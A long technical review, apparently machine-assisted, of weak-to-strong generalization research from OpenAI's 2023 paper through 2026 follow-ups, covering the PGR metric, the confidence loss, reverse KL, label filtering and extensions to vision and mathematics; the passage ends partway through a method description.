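# Weak-to-strong generalization after OpenAI's 2023 paper: follow-up research from 2024 to 2026

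## What did OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiment do, and what did it find?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large AI model learns a task from the answers of a smaller, less accurate model and becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had formed that July to study how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Their paper describes an experimental design that anyone with two models of different sizes can copy, and reports results on OpenAI's own models. Other researchers may find the design useful even if they fail to reproduce a given result.

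Developers train AI assistants mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, a reviewer who can't follow the code can't tell whether it does what the user asked, whether the model described it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Some of the reviewer's ratings will be wrong, and nobody will know which. The problem behind the paper is what a very capable model would learn from such ratings.

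In 2023 nobody could test this directly, because superhuman models did not exist. Even with such a model, researchers would not have known how to measure whether it was behaving well. Earlier work had either treated the problem in theory and toy examples, or had studied people supervising models whose work they could still check. Burns and colleagues proposed substituting a small model for the human and a large model for the superhuman system. This keeps the one relation they cared about, a supervisor less capable than the model it supervises. The experiment needs no human labellers, runs on any pair of models and any task with known answers, and can be scored against those answers. They listed several ways in which a small model is a poor stand-in for a person, but they thought the substitution removed one of the main gaps in earlier experiments.

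Training pushes the large model to copy its teacher, and a perfect copy would repeat every mistake. OpenAI's researchers hoped the model would do better through elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. A large model has already read an enormous amount of text. If it can write complicated code, it has probably also learned what separates code that follows an instruction from code that doesn't. The labels then only need to indicate which distinction the supervisor has in mind, not teach it, and labels with many errors might be good enough for that.

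Neither outcome was obvious beforehand. In a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given a few days before the paper came out, Burns (2023) said he had conflicting intuitions about the outcome. When he asked the audience what they expected, somebody seems to have guessed that the large model would get worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes an alternative to the elicitation explanation. To explain how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and finish at 75%, it points to complementary knowledge. Teacher and student get different questions right, so the student can learn from the teacher while keeping what it already knew. On this account, the labels may carry some new information.

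### Three training runs and one score

For each task, the experiment has three training runs. Each run finetunes a model that has already learned from general text, which means training it further on examples of that task.

1. **The weak supervisor.** The experimenters finetune a small model on correct labels. This model then predicts the answers for a separate set of examples, and its predictions become the weak labels.
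2. **The strong student.** They finetune a large model on the weak labels. In this run the large model gets no correct labels at all.
3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels.

All three models then face the same test questions, and the experimenters mark them against the correct answers.

For the language tasks, OpenAI's researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Otherwise, the supervisor would have been labelling examples whose answers it had already seen, and its labels would have been more accurate than those it could give for new examples. The labels on these tasks were also "soft", meaning that the supervisor gave a probability, say 0.7 for yes, so the student had some indication of how sure the supervisor was.

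The ceiling run gives the experiment its scale. Burns described it in the talk as, loosely, the model "trying its best" at the task. A student that falls short of the ceiling has the capacity to do better, and the weak labels have failed to bring it out. The paper turns this into a number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

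Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that does worse gets a negative score, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0, so the experiment can succeed only if the student is somewhat bad at its literal training objective.

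PGR is a measure of how well the supervision worked, and it can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how good the resulting model is. A small side experiment in the paper shows the difference. The authors used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for two newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels:

| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
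|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. PGR is also more sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. If they are two points apart, one point of noise in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5.

PGR doesn't compare the weakly supervised student with a large model trained directly on the correct labels that were used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second score for this comparison, which divides the error of a large model trained on that small correctly labelled set by the error of the weakly supervised student. A score below 1 means that training directly on the correct labels worked better. The omission is defensible in OpenAI's case, since the experiment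 is meant to imitate a future in which nobody has correct labels for the hard tasks. It matters more for anyone who wants to use weak supervision to save money today.

### The models and the tasks

The models came from the GPT-4 family, a series of OpenAI models that share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset but differ in size. All of them were base models, trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In the paper, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of the family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

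The authors chose three kinds of task:

- **Language classification.** They took 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and similar matters, and turned each into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model has to say whether the answer is right. They balanced the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.
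- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the moves of a game up to some position and has to write the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and the student from another 50,000 that the supervisor had labelled. This is the only one of the three in which the model produces an answer instead of judging one.
- **ChatGPT reward modelling.** A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and RLHF uses it to train the assistant. The authors used OpenAI's private data for ChatGPT's reward models. They measured how often the reward model picked the answer people preferred and stopped there, without training an assistant against it.

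Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to what developers do when they align a model, so a poor result there matters more than a poor result on chess. Outsiders can't rerun the reward modelling experiments because the data are private. When OpenAI announced the paper in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), it released code for the other experiments and opened a $10 million grants programme for work on superhuman alignment.

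To find out whether a training method works, experimenters have to score the student against correct answers, and if they do that often enough they will start picking methods that happen to suit the test. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they scored students this way many times. To limit the problem, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, and tuned their settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. This protects the language results fairly well. Chess and reward modelling are single tasks, so there they could hold out only the largest model.

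### What naive finetuning recovered

In the first experiments, the student trained on the weak labels with only the ordinary loss, an approach the paper calls naive finetuning. The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every setting and at almost every combination of student and supervisor sizes. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. According to the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, but a later passage gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two passages may refer to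 different supervisors, though both quote the same figure for the improved method, so the safest summary is a range from a quarter to a half.

On the language tasks, the trend in PGR is probably more encouraging than its level. Larger students made better use of the same supervisor, which matters because the worry about superhuman models is that the distance between supervisor and student will keep growing. In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the distance between supervisor and student was small. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20% even when the supervisor was fairly close to the student in size.

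In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no finetuning. The base models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already find good moves, but finetuning on the weak labels made them worse at it. PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so a student can have a positive PGR even if it lost ability in training.

At Burns's talk, an audience member asked whether ignoring the weak labels altogether would work better. Burns answered that simply prompting the model is competitive with weak supervision at the very largest sizes but does much worse at smaller ones. The paper's experiment on seven language tasks supports his answer. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as finetuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. Prompting the largest students with weakly labelled examples matched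 or beat naive finetuning on weak labels. So GPT-4's knowledge of familiar language tasks was not hard to elicit, and naive finetuning deserves only modest credit for eliciting it. The smaller students are more interesting because prompting them did not work well, yet they still outperformed their supervisors when trained on weak labels.

The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI repeated the three-run design with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap to recover. Their default recipe included a version of OpenAI's confidence term, but plain finetuning did about as well. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes the effect as both counter-intuitive and common.

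Burns and colleagues used the same numbers to warn that if naive training on weak labels leaves most of the gap open, ordinary RLHF with human raters may fail to bring out what a superhuman model can do. The introduction to the 2023 preprint says that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to such models. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, the same sentence says "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the step from small models to human raters is an analogy and the worst figures come from one dataset.

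Another experiment tested elicitation more directly, using a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and its accuracy shows how plainly those activations encode the answer. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the untouched base model reached 72%, against 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. When the researchers first finetuned the model on weak labels and then fitted the same kind of probe, it reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the finetuned model's own output, so some of the missing performance was already inside the student. The probe can't serve as a training method in the situation the experiment imitates, because it needs correct labels, but it is the best evidence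 in the paper that weak labels elicit knowledge the model already had.

### Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes

The student in this experiment can learn the patterns in its supervisor's mistakes and repeat them on questions it has never seen. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. With unlimited data, naive training ought to end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

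OpenAI's researchers tracked test accuracy during training on the reward modelling task. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, and the fall began well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising particular examples can't have caused the fall.

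To measure how much this reduced performance, they stopped training when accuracy on the correct test labels was highest. They call this cheating because nobody would have those labels in the real problem. It raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and by 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. On the language tasks, they also tried stopping without using correct labels, when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest, but this recovered only about a third of the benefit. The cheating figures are probably slightly too high, because the best point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

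The naive students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, on all three tasks, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. Unexpectedly to the researchers, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The researchers tentatively suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models when the finetuning data are limited.

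If so, the kind of mistake should matter as well as the number. OpenAI tested this with artificial supervisors that were as accurate as a real weak model but made different mistakes. When the wrong labels fell on random examples, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the wrong labels fell on the longest examples, an easy pattern to learn, students overfitted quickly. Students trained by real weak models improved at first and then overfitted. A supervisor's accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict how good its student will be, and any forecast about human supervisors would need to account for the kinds of errors people make.

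In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still describe overfitting as a significant problem. They also report that discarding wrong labels tends to discard good questions, and the student then does badly on hard questions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in one mathematical model of training with plentiful data, stopping early is enough for a student to outperform its supervisor.

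### Attempts to recover more

The paper's best-known remedy is a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. On the language tasks, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Two other remedies had partial success, each on a different task.

In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Alignment researchers have long hoped to use a similar process, aligning a slightly superhuman model and having it help align the next. For chess, OpenAI put two intermediate model sizes between the supervisor and the final student and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the gap between supervisor and student grew, whereas it had levelled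 off under naive finetuning.

Outside chess, preliminary tests of bootstrapping showed small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. The paper suggests that bootstrapping helped on chess because naively finetuned students did well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large, so splitting a large gap into smaller ones should help. On the other tasks, a large gap did little harm, so the intermediate models had little to fix. This explanation seems right, but it also means that bootstrapping helps least on reward modelling, where improvement is most needed.

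For reward modelling, the researchers tried generative finetuning. They suspected that a base model has no ready-made representation of which of two answers a person would prefer, which leaves little for weak labels to bring out. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the answers that people had rated worst, but left out all the ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The extra step also improves a model trained on correct labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too, to keep the comparison fair. Together with the cheating form of early stopping, it brought PGR to about 30 to 40%.

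The researchers had reservations about even this gain, because people or stronger models had written some of the answers in those conversations. The student may therefore have picked up good behaviour from text that a truly weak supervisor could not have provided. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with answers from weaker models only.

The appendix lists many methods that did not beat naive finetuning in early tests, though none was carefully tuned: stronger weight decay, dropout, restricting finetuning to small low-rank changes, rephrasing the questions and demanding consistent answers, loss functions designed for noisy labels, and averaging the model's weights over training. Keeping only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they reached 70 to 80%.

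Burns and colleagues found that none of their methods works consistently in all settings, and they present them as proofs of concept that they would not recommend for use. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks, bootstrapping on chess, and generative finetuning on reward modelling. The researchers identified the best method for each task by checking results against the correct answers, which people choosing a method to supervise a superhuman model would not have.

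## Does the auxiliary confidence loss work on other models?

On open models, the auxiliary confidence loss usually helps a little and occasionally hurts. In tests that EleutherAI and others ran in 2024 and 2025, the gains were far smaller than the jump from about 25% to nearly 80% that OpenAI reported on its language tasks. But those tests used much smaller gaps between supervisor and student, and OpenAI also saw little benefit from the loss at small gaps.

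### How the loss works

In naive finetuning, the training target for each example is the weak label. The confidence loss replaces it with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and this target. α sets how much the student's own prediction counts, and at α = 0 the method is the same as naive finetuning.

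Suppose the weak label for a yes-or-no question is 0.3, which leans towards no, and the student predicts 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training on this target lowers the student's prediction a little but keeps it at yes, whereas training on the weak label alone would lower it to a no.

At α = 0.5, the target never crosses to the weak label's side of 0.5 when the student and supervisor disagree. A rounded student prediction of 1 contributes 0.5 to the target by itself, and a rounded prediction of 0 contributes nothing. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually, from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Halfway through the warm-up to 0.5, α is 0.25 and the target in the example is 0.475, still just on the supervisor's side. The weak labels therefore have most of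 their influence early on, when the student is learning what the task is. Once α reaches 0.5, a confident weak label can still bring the target close to 0.5, where a small change is enough to flip the student's rounded answer.

OpenAI's researchers also reset the cut-off for rounding with each batch of examples, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the predictions became 1. This presumably stops the student from drifting towards one answer for everything, but it relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are yes. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the weak labels. The balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but a large difference for a few. Balancing is practical only when a task has few possible answers, so the loss is hard to apply to tasks where the model writes text.

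The method closely resembles entropy minimization, an older technique for training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so penalizing entropy pushes a model towards definite answers. If the student's prediction is not rounded, the added term is exactly an entropy penalty. OpenAI also tried a plain entropy penalty, which generally did worse than the rounded version in full finetuning.

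### OpenAI's gain and its baseline

OpenAI's figure of nearly 80% is a median, and on many of the datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little, or hurt somewhat, on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

The paper gives two figures for how much of the gap naive finetuning recovers, 25% and about half. The auxiliary confidence loss recovers 80%, so it adds 55 points over the first figure and about 30 over the second. The 25% is the better baseline for judging the loss because it comes from the same supervisor, student and tasks as the 80%. The higher figure probably comes from a somewhat larger supervisor that still counts as GPT-2-level, though Burns and colleagues don't specify which model they mean. An appendix also gives roughly 0.2 for naive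 finetuning and 0.8 for the loss.

Some evidence suggests that the loss works as intended, by letting the student disagree with its supervisor's mistakes. Students trained with it copied fewer of those mistakes. They also overfitted less. On the language tasks with large gaps, stopping training when accuracy against the correct answers peaked added only about 5 percentage points of PGR, compared with 15 under naive finetuning. In a few of the most successful settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

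OpenAI also tested the loss when copying the supervisor was trivially easy. Every question included an added sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002 for naive finetuning and 0.046 for the confidence loss, with a lot of variation between tasks. So the 80% depends on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to imitate, and the loss can't make easily imitated errors hard to imitate.

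### EleutherAI's test at a small gap

In 2024, EleutherAI repeated the three-run design with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, and also compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy. It used OpenAI's 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more. Four of these 25 left no gap to recover, so the comparison covers the other 21. Instead of accuracy, the team measured ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen yes item above a randomly chosen no item. This measure doesn't penalize a model for putting the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place.

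The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI tested whether the average improvement could be chance, and got p = 0.135 from a paired t-test and p = 0.079 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranking of the differences instead of their raw size. Both tests were one-sided, and neither p-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05. A fair coin would come up heads 16 or more times in 21 throws only about 1.3% of the time, so the number of wins alone looks like stronger evidence. The two tests also take account of the size of the differences, and their weaker results suggest that the confidence loss did a fair amount of damage on some of the five datasets where it did worse.

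EleutherAI tried several other ways of giving the student's own knowledge more weight:

- **Relabelling.** The team had the trained student label its own training data again and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- **Other losses.** One was the plain entropy penalty. Another trained the student only on examples about which it was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy.
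- **Probes.** The team fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations, using the weak labels. They used these classifiers to answer the test questions directly, to relabel the training data, and to discard the 10% of weak labels with which the classifier disagreed most. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary training, though they won on an occasional dataset.

EleutherAI took this to mean that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That's possible, but the failed methods all rely on the student's own predictions or activations, so they would all fail if those added little at this scale.

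None of this refutes OpenAI's result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graph, guessing that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and assuming that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. Llama 3 8B is 16 times as large as its supervisor, so on this assumption it took about 256 times the compute to train. OpenAI's models span a factor of about ten million in compute. The loss also makes little difference in the part of OpenAI's graph that matches EleutherAI's pair, so a small, uncertain gain is about what one would expect from the original results. EleutherAI warned that its negative findings might not hold for larger models. Results also varied so much between datasets that the team thought anyone relying on such methods would need a trusted validation set.

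### A retest at a wider gap

A better test of OpenAI's claim needs a larger gap between supervisor and student. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used GPT-2 to supervise Alibaba's Qwen-14B. If they used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the student is more than 100 times as large, and the difference in compute is about four orders of magnitude by EleutherAI's rule of thumb. That is far more than in EleutherAI's experiments, but well short of the seven orders of magnitude in OpenAI's. They ran the same comparison with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, and based the training on OpenAI's published code with its default settings.

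Besides the confidence loss, they tested reverse KL divergence, which changes how training scores the student against a weak label, and a selective method of their own, which uses a weak label only where the student probably doesn't know the answer. The figures are PGR in percent:

| Supervisor | Dataset | Naive | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
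| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 44.6 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six comparisons, by as much as 15 points. With GPT-2 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it made the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). OpenAI's results suggest that the loss should help more when the gap between supervisor and student is wider, but in this table the average gain is about 2 points with GPT-2, the weaker supervisor, and about 10 with Qwen-1.8B. Three datasets without error bars can't establish a trend, and the BoolQ result accounts for most of the difference. Still, the effect OpenAI found should have begun to appear in a test like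 this, and it is clear only on SciQ, a set of science questions.

A possible reason is that the loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, right or wrong. GPT-2 was right about 65% of the time on both SciQ and BoolQ. The naive student reached 78% on SciQ but only 66% on BoolQ, so rounding the predictions on BoolQ would have turned many wrong answers into confident targets. This can't fully explain the results, because on CosmosQA with the larger supervisor, the naive student was right 81% of the time and the loss still didn't help.

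Other researchers let the weight on the student's prediction vary during training. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) does this, combining cross-entropy with a confidence loss to train a model on 700,000 labelled pairs of videos. The idea has spread beyond language models, but that doesn't show that it improves results. Lang and colleagues tested an adaptive version designed for vision models, and it did worse than naive finetuning on all three datasets with GPT-2 as supervisor.

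### Reverse KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the result depends on their order. Naive finetuning in effect minimises the forward version, which sums weak label × log(weak label / student's prediction) over the possible answers. The reverse version swaps the two and sums student's prediction × log(student's prediction / weak label).

The difference matters most when the weak label is close to 0.5. If the weak label is 0.6 and the student predicts 0.99, the forward loss is about 1.18 and the reverse loss about 0.46, so reverse KL penalises the student much less for being more confident than its supervisor. It still penalises contradiction. If the weak label is 0.99 and the student predicts 0.01, both losses are about 4.5. On any single example, reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the weak label exactly, whereas the confidence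 loss can set a target that favours the opposite answer.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested this on reward modelling, the task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. They used two public datasets of human or AI preferences, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. Their models were small, with GPT-2 models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion, so the students were at most about 14 times as large as their supervisors. Averaged over three runs, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 GPT-2 comparisons, and the researchers saw similar trends with Pythia.

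They also tried reverse cross-entropy, which did as well as or better than ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This loss equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction, so it already penalizes indecision, much as the confidence loss does. On the harmlessness data, adding OpenAI's confidence term to ordinary cross-entropy improved results modestly. Adding it to reverse cross-entropy consistently produced a better student than adding it to ordinary cross-entropy.

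Yao and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for larger models, and Lang and colleagues partly answered that question. With Qwen-14B as the student, reverse KL beat naive finetuning in all six comparisons, by 2 to 16 points. A separate group has therefore reproduced the gain on different tasks and with a much wider gap between supervisor and student. Reverse KL also beat the confidence loss in four of the six comparisons and lost to it only on SciQ. It looks like the safer choice of the two, although with GPT-2 as supervisor its advantage was only about 2 points on two of the three datasets.

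It's less clear in theory that reverse KL is responsible for the improvement. Yao and colleagues prove a guarantee for reverse KL that they don't have for forward KL. But in synthetic experiments in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student's improvement roughly matched its disagreement with the supervisor under both losses. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL could make results worse when weak labels are extremely noisy, because it concentrates on whatever answer the supervisor favours.

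### Choosing which labels to use

The selective method of Lang and colleagues had the highest PGR in every row of the table. It trains the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the method uses the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The confidence loss mixes in the student's prediction on every example, whether or not the student is likely to be right.

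To learn to estimate whether it can answer a question, the student needs questions with correct answers, which Lang and colleagues took from ARC, a set of school science questions. Naive finetuning and the confidence loss don't use these extra labels, so the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers also ran a control in which the student learned to make the estimate but never used it to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this raised PGR on SciQ from 44.8% to 64.4%, compared with 70.8% for the full method. On CosmosQA, it accounted for about a third of the full method's gain. Some of the improvement therefore comes from training on extra correct labels rather than from choosing between labels.

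The estimate also gets less reliable on unfamiliar material. Lang and colleagues measured how well the estimate separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After training on ARC, the estimate scored 89 on SciQ but 48 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When trained on GSM8K itself, it scored 69 there. They describe the transfer between tasks and difficulties as decent, but their figures don't support that, at least for mathematics.

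A simpler approach is to discard the weak labels that seem unreliable. OpenAI found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, but *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports that filtering out uncertain weak labels is effective. To avoid losing good questions along with bad labels, Shi and colleagues train the student on the labels that pass the filter, then have it answer the discarded questions and use its more consistent answers as new training data.

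*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using multiple-choice questions. The supervisors were the smallest models in two open families, and the students were up to 13 times the supervisor's size in OLMo2 and up to 23 times in Qwen3. Choosing the labels the supervisor was most confident about gave almost the same accuracy as choosing labels at random, ranging from 0.3 points worse to 0.4 points better across eight pairs of models. OpenAI also had mostly negative results when it filtered labels by confidence. However, adding five worked examples to the supervisor's prompt in *Trust Functions* made its confidence noticeably more useful for choosing labels.

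Their own filter, a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right, did much better. They trained it on one benchmark with known answers and applied it to others. With OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B, the student reached 74.7% accuracy with random selection, 80.9% with their filter and 81.2% with correct labels. With Qwen3-0.6B supervising Qwen3-14B, the figures were 86.0%, 87.1% and 87.0%, in the same order.

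Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe such results as near-lossless. Their "recovery" score measures how much of the improvement from training on correct labels the student achieved, starting from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. The untrained Qwen3-14B was already right 79.4% of the time, compared with 52.6% for its supervisor, so its PGR would be about 0.78 before any training. Even random selection would have a PGR of 0.97. The recovery score is stricter in this case, and its percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's 80%.

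The filter works by leaving a much more accurate set of weak labels. On the multiple-choice tasks with Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. The student then has few mistakes to overcome. The difficult part is the filtering, because the filter has to recognise correct answers on tasks where nobody can check them. It kept working when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a new benchmark with the same answer format, but got worse when they moved it between formats, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

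## What did later papers keep of the setup, and what did they change?

Nearly every follow-up kept the weaker model as supervisor, but many reintroduced correct answers into the experiment. OpenAI's design imitates a future in which nobody can check the answers, so if correct answers help train the student, a good result no longer shows that weak supervision was enough.

The original design has five parts that other researchers could take or leave separately:

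1. A weaker model supplies the supervision.
2. The student gets no correct answers in training.
3. A ceiling run shows what the same student can do with correct answers.
4. PGR combines the three results into one score.
5. The weak model stands for people and the strong model for superhuman AI.

Burns and colleagues expected others to change the setup, and wanted later versions to resemble the supervision of superhuman models more closely. They also noted that a method that recovered more of the gap would be useful immediately. Most of the papers below moved to new tasks or looked for practical benefits, and few tried to make the resemblance closer.

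### Image classifiers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, brought the design to image classifiers about two months after OpenAI's paper. In some of their experiments the student learned only from a smaller network's predictions, as in the original. Here are three of them, with accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Supervisor | Plain distillation | OpenAI's confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Ceiling |
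|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
| iNaturalist | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |

Plain distillation corresponds to naive finetuning. The adaptive loss, the researchers' version of the confidence loss, sets the weight on the student's prediction separately for each image. Lang and colleagues later had poor results with it on language models. Across the three datasets, PGR works out to 0.62, 0.53 and 0.48 for plain distillation, and 0.68, 0.58 and 0.58 for the adaptive loss. The basic effect therefore carries over to images, and the special losses add very little on the first two datasets.

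The CIFAR-100 students apparently started from random weights, as is usual in research on distillation. If so, they had no earlier knowledge for the labels to elicit, so elicitation can't explain why they outperformed their supervisor by at least six points.

Guo and colleagues gave more prominence to a different set of experiments, in which the student had the correct labels as well as the supervisor's predictions. Their abstract's claim to beat finetuning on the whole dataset rests on these experiments. On ImageNet, both kinds of label together gave 83.86%, against 83.53% for correct labels alone. This doesn't test weak supervision, though it may interest someone who already has correct labels. When the student had only the supervisor's predictions, it stayed a point below the ceiling. Students in older teacher-student research also saw correct labels, which was part of how Burns and colleagues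 had distinguished their own design from that work.

### Worked solutions in mathematics

The student models in OpenAI's paper mostly answered yes-or-no questions. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) had its student write out solutions to mathematics problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The setup followed OpenAI's closely, with the supervisor's written solutions as weak labels and a ceiling run for comparison. The student was Llama2-70b, and the three supervisors, Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, scored between 25% and 60% on GSM8K.

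Naive finetuning did badly here. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the student scored 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with the supervisor's 25.2%, and 10.0% on MATH, compared with 11.6%. Yang and colleagues take the MATH result as proof that naive finetuning is inadequate for hard reasoning. The difference on MATH is eight problems out of 500, so the student may not have become worse than its supervisor there, but there is no sign that it became better.

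When the researchers also put four of Gemma-2b's solutions into the student's prompt, without any finetuning, the student scored 56.5% on GSM8K. So Llama2-70b could already solve more than half of these problems, and finetuning on 7,000 weak solutions suppressed that ability. Some of OpenAI's chess students had a similar but much smaller loss.

The confidence loss doesn't suit tasks in which the model writes text, so Yang and colleagues developed a different method:

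1. The student, with four weak solutions in its prompt, solves every training problem itself. The researchers keep only the problems on which its final answer matches the supervisor's.
2. They finetune the student on these solutions. On GSM8K they do this twice.
3. The improved student solves each problem several times. If one answer comes up often enough, the researchers treat it as correct.
4. They train the student to prefer solutions that reach this answer over solutions that don't. When the supervisor got a different answer, its solution becomes the bad example.

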